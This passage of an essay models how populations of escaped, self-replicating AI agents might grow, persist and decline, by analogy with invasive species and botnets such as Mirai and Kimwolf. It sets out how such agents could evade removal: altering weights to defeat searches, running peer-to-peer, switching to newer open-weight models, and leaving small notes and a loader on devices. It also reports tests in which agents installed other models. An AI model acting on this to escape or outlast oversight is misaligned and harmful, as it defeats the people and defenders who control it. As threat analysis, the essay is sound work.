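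Several other well-known collapses may have been low points in a population cycle. A competitor that arrived later probably caused some collapses. Simberloff and Gibbons concluded that the chance of a collapse is no reason to leave an invader alone, except perhaps for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly, and that even those may do lasting damage before they collapse.

Other ecologists think collapses are common. Strayer and colleagues cite a study that found them in many introduced bird populations, and biologists have recorded collapses or large declines in nearly all the major invasive ants. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A common method compares the highest recorded count with a later low one. But even a population that fluctuates around a steady level has a highest year, and later years will look like a collapse in comparison. When Strayer and colleagues tried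 the method on simulated data, it greatly overestimated how often collapses happened and how severe they were.

News reports about botnets invite the same mistake, since they tend to give the peak number of infected devices.

### Food that agents don't eat up

The reindeer's lichen and the wolves' deer became scarcer as the animals ate them, but running an agent does not use up the processor. A population of agents that ran short of compute would therefore be more likely to level off than to destroy its supply.

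Money may be more like lichen, because agents that live on one scam could use up their income as victims and banks learn to recognise it. A population living on stolen accounts could crash because owners are slow to notice the theft. If owners notice only when the monthly bill arrives, and agents double every day and a half, as Guan and colleagues' worm did in its test network, there is time for twenty doublings, or a millionfold increase, before the first owner complains. The agents would fill the available accounts long before then, and would lose many of them at about the same time. Strayer and colleagues note that population models with long delays can produce a boom followed by extinction.

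Animals age and die even in the best conditions, but a weights file doesn't age. The disk that stores it will eventually fail, though an exact copy on another disk works just as well. An agent that runs out of compute stops running, but its weights file remains. A winter that kills 99% of a herd leaves few animals to breed, whereas if a power cut stopped 99% of a population of agents, most could resume once the power returned, provided that something on each machine restarted them.

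### One weakness in every copy

Disease is more dangerous to a population when its members are alike, because whatever kills one is likely to kill the others. Copies of one AI model are more alike than the animals in any herd. Suppose a new detection rule has a 95% chance of catching any given agent. If 1,000 agents differ enough for their chances to be independent, about 50 will escape, and the chance of catching all of them is practically zero. If the 1,000 are identical in every way that matters to the rule, there is a 95% chance that it catches all of them and a 5% chance that it catches none. The rule catches 950 agents on average in both cases, but it is likely to catch all of them only if they are identical.

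Defenders have already removed large groups of devices that shared a weakness. On 2 November 2026 Google, Japan's National Police Agency and several security companies announced that they had disrupted X.CPE, a botnet in more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet Hidden in More Than 1.3 Million TV Set-Top* (2026) explains that the botnet's makers had put it in the boxes' built-in software before anyone bought the boxes. Google also expected the action to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other hijacked devices, because it removed control addresses those devices relied on. The participants gave these figures on the day of the announcement, so the figures don't show how long the effect lasted.

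Most botnets wait for orders from a control server, and defenders disable them by seizing it. Rogue agents would not necessarily have that weakness, because an agent that decides its own next step would carry on without a server. The copies would share their model, the program around it and perhaps the flaw they used to break in. Patching the flaw stops them from reaching new machines but doesn't remove those already inside. Searching for an exact copy of the weights file is easy, but changing a single number in the file defeats the simplest kind of search. Text that made one copy shut itself down might work on all of them, at least until agents that hadn't read it learned to avoid it.

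### Conficker, Mirai and Kimwolf

Computer worms and botnets are the nearest thing to a record of established software populations. Some have lasted for many years after defenders learned how to stop them.

Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from late 2008, infected millions of them. Defenders took over the web addresses it contacted for instructions, and its makers abandoned it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines. The worm was no longer useful to anyone, but it remained on computers that their owners hadn't cleaned or replaced.

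The Mirai botnet of 2016 was easier to remove from a single device. It ran only in the device's working memory, so switching a camera off and on again erased it. But the camera still had the same weak password, and other infected devices were constantly looking for such cameras, so it could be infected again within minutes. A variation on the logistic rule shows why restarts alone made little difference. If x is the share of vulnerable devices that are infected, b is the rate at which each infected device takes over others when nearly all are free, and d is the rate at which restarts clear a device, then:

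dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − dx

The infected share of devices stops changing at 1 − d/b, where b is the rate at which an infected device could take over others if none were already infected, and d is the rate at which restarts clear each device. Suppose a camera infected with Mirai could take over one other a day, and owners restart each camera every twenty days. Then d/b is 0.05, and 95% of the cameras are infected at any time. If owners restarted them every two days, half would still be infected. Mirai would die out only if restarts cleared devices at least as fast as it could take them over.

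Changing a camera's password removes it from the vulnerable group. Internet providers also warned customers affected by Mirai and limited them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget reported was very effective. This helps because a confined device can't infect others while its owner fixes it.

Mirai's author published its code in 2016, and other people have been making variants ever since. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Mirai accounted for 92.9% of the different malware files that the security company Zscaler saw in attacks on internet-connected devices, according to Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026). Each variant counts as a different file, so Mirai's share of infected devices could be different. The report also describes old devices that stay in use after their makers have stopped supporting them. Attackers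 were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

The Sality botnet lasted even longer, running for 23 years before authorities and security specialists dismantled it in September 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its survival to a peer-to-peer design, in which infected computers communicate with one another, with no central server to seize. A population of rogue agents could easily have the same design.

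Kimwolf, the botnet Anthropic used for its estimate for television boxes, has had a less steady history. Its operators started it in October 2025 using an older botnet, Aisuru, and it soon passed two million devices. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf exploited. This slowed its spread somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but other botnets copied the method and began to compete for the same devices. In early February the operators lost more than 600,000 infected systems through a mistake of their own (Krebs on Security, 2026).

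On 19 March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May police arrested a Canadian man who they allege ran Kimwolf. But Palo Alto Networks researchers found that a new version had been active since February, a month before the seizures. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, this version finds its control server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which no company can take down, and falls back on the anonymity network Tor if that fails. It isn't clear whether the same people made the new version. CyberScoop gives no count of infected devices, so its article doesn't show how far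 Kimwolf recovered.

Fewer devices may not mean less harm either. ITPro's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* reports that attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026, partly because of the March operation, but that the largest attack was 85% bigger than the largest a year earlier. The figures come from Link11, which sells protection against such attacks. Attacks have become more powerful partly because criminals have hijacked more cloud servers, and a few thousand of those can produce a larger attack than millions of cameras. Similarly, a fall in the number of machines held by rogue agents could hide a move from television boxes to data-centre servers.

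### Losing ground to newer models

A model's weights stay the same while the machines around it change. Owners replace devices, providers close accounts, and defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws. An old agent would gradually find fewer places it could break into.

Replacement is slow, however. Suppose owners of the two million television boxes replace a fifth of those remaining each year with models that agents can't hijack. Half would be gone in about three years, but 215,000 would remain after ten years, enough for about 14,000 copies at fifteen boxes each. If the new boxes were as easy to hijack as the old ones, replacement would hardly reduce the population.

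Newer rogue agents could displace older ones much faster. In the Mirai example, the infection leaves only 5% of the cameras free. Suppose a weaker strain, which takes over 0.8 cameras a day instead of one, competes for the same cameras. For each camera it held, it would gain 0.04 a day (0.8 × 0.05) and lose 0.05. The weaker strain would halve about every ten weeks until none was left, even though it could have held 94% of the cameras alone.

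A gap of that size between models is plausible. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Opus 4, which was released only nine months earlier. But an older and smaller model may survive on machines that can't run a newer one.

This kind of decline would not help people much. In the Great Lakes, the quagga mussel has largely replaced the zebra mussel, and Strayer and colleagues report that this greatly increased the total number of the two mussels and the damage they do. An old population of agents could likewise disappear because a worse one had taken its machines.

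An agent could also avoid becoming obsolete by changing models. In Palisade's tests, Claude agents installed a Qwen model. An escaped agent could similarly download a newer open-weight model and give it the old one's notes and instructions. The population would then continue without the original model.

### If agents repair their own methods

Conficker's makers stopped maintaining it, and people rebuilt Kimwolf when it needed new ways to reach its control servers. An agent that could do this work itself would not depend on its makers, who might lose interest or go to prison. This is an inference, because nobody has studied an established population of agents that fix their own methods.

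Suppose that patches and replacements close 10% of the machines that agents can hijack each month. If there are two million at first and the agents never learn a new method, about 565,000 will be left after a year and 160,000 after two. If the agents also find flaws that open another 50,000 machines a month, the supply will fall towards 500,000 and level off there, because repairs will then close as many machines as the agents open. To push the supply lower, defenders would have to fix flaws faster than the agents found them.

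Agents could not repair everything. Michael Bailey, the botnet specialist, told Engadget that some worms can change their appearance and behaviour, but that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. Anthropic's researchers did not attempt such retraining. Bailey also expects misbehaving agents to have trouble with well-protected devices.

Repairs can also go wrong, as when Kimwolf's operators lost their 600,000 systems while testing changes on the live botnet. Agents that share their notes could spread a bad change through the whole population, as the July agents spread a mistaken belief about the scorer. Testing each change on a few copies first would avoid most such failures, and there is no obvious reason a capable agent couldn't do that.

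### Fewer agents, or none

Simberloff and Gibbons distinguish species that fall to a low point and recover from species that die out. Extinction is most likely on a small island. The reindeer of St Matthew could not recover once they had no male able to breed, since no others could walk there. An invader can also live unnoticed in small numbers for years until a change in its surroundings lets it multiply, as the spiny water flea did in Lake Mendota in Wisconsin.

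A population of rogue agents could fall to zero running copies without disappearing, because stored files can be run again later. Suppose a population leaves its files on 1,000 hijacked machines, and owners wipe or replace a fifth of the remaining machines each year. After ten years, about 107 machines would still hold the files. Most of these copies would never run again, but a single one could restart the population if a program or a person started it on a suitable machine.

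Anthropic's researchers expect something like this. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they suggest preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", and say one form could be a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly protected devices. The botnets support only part of this forecast. Their software can remain on neglected machines for a decade or two, but people maintained the botnets that stayed dangerous.

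Searching for large model files would not find every stored agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, so an agent only needs to leave behind its instructions and notes, which might be a few pages of text, and a small program that fetches a model and starts it. These would be harder to spot on a television box than tens of gigabytes of model files.
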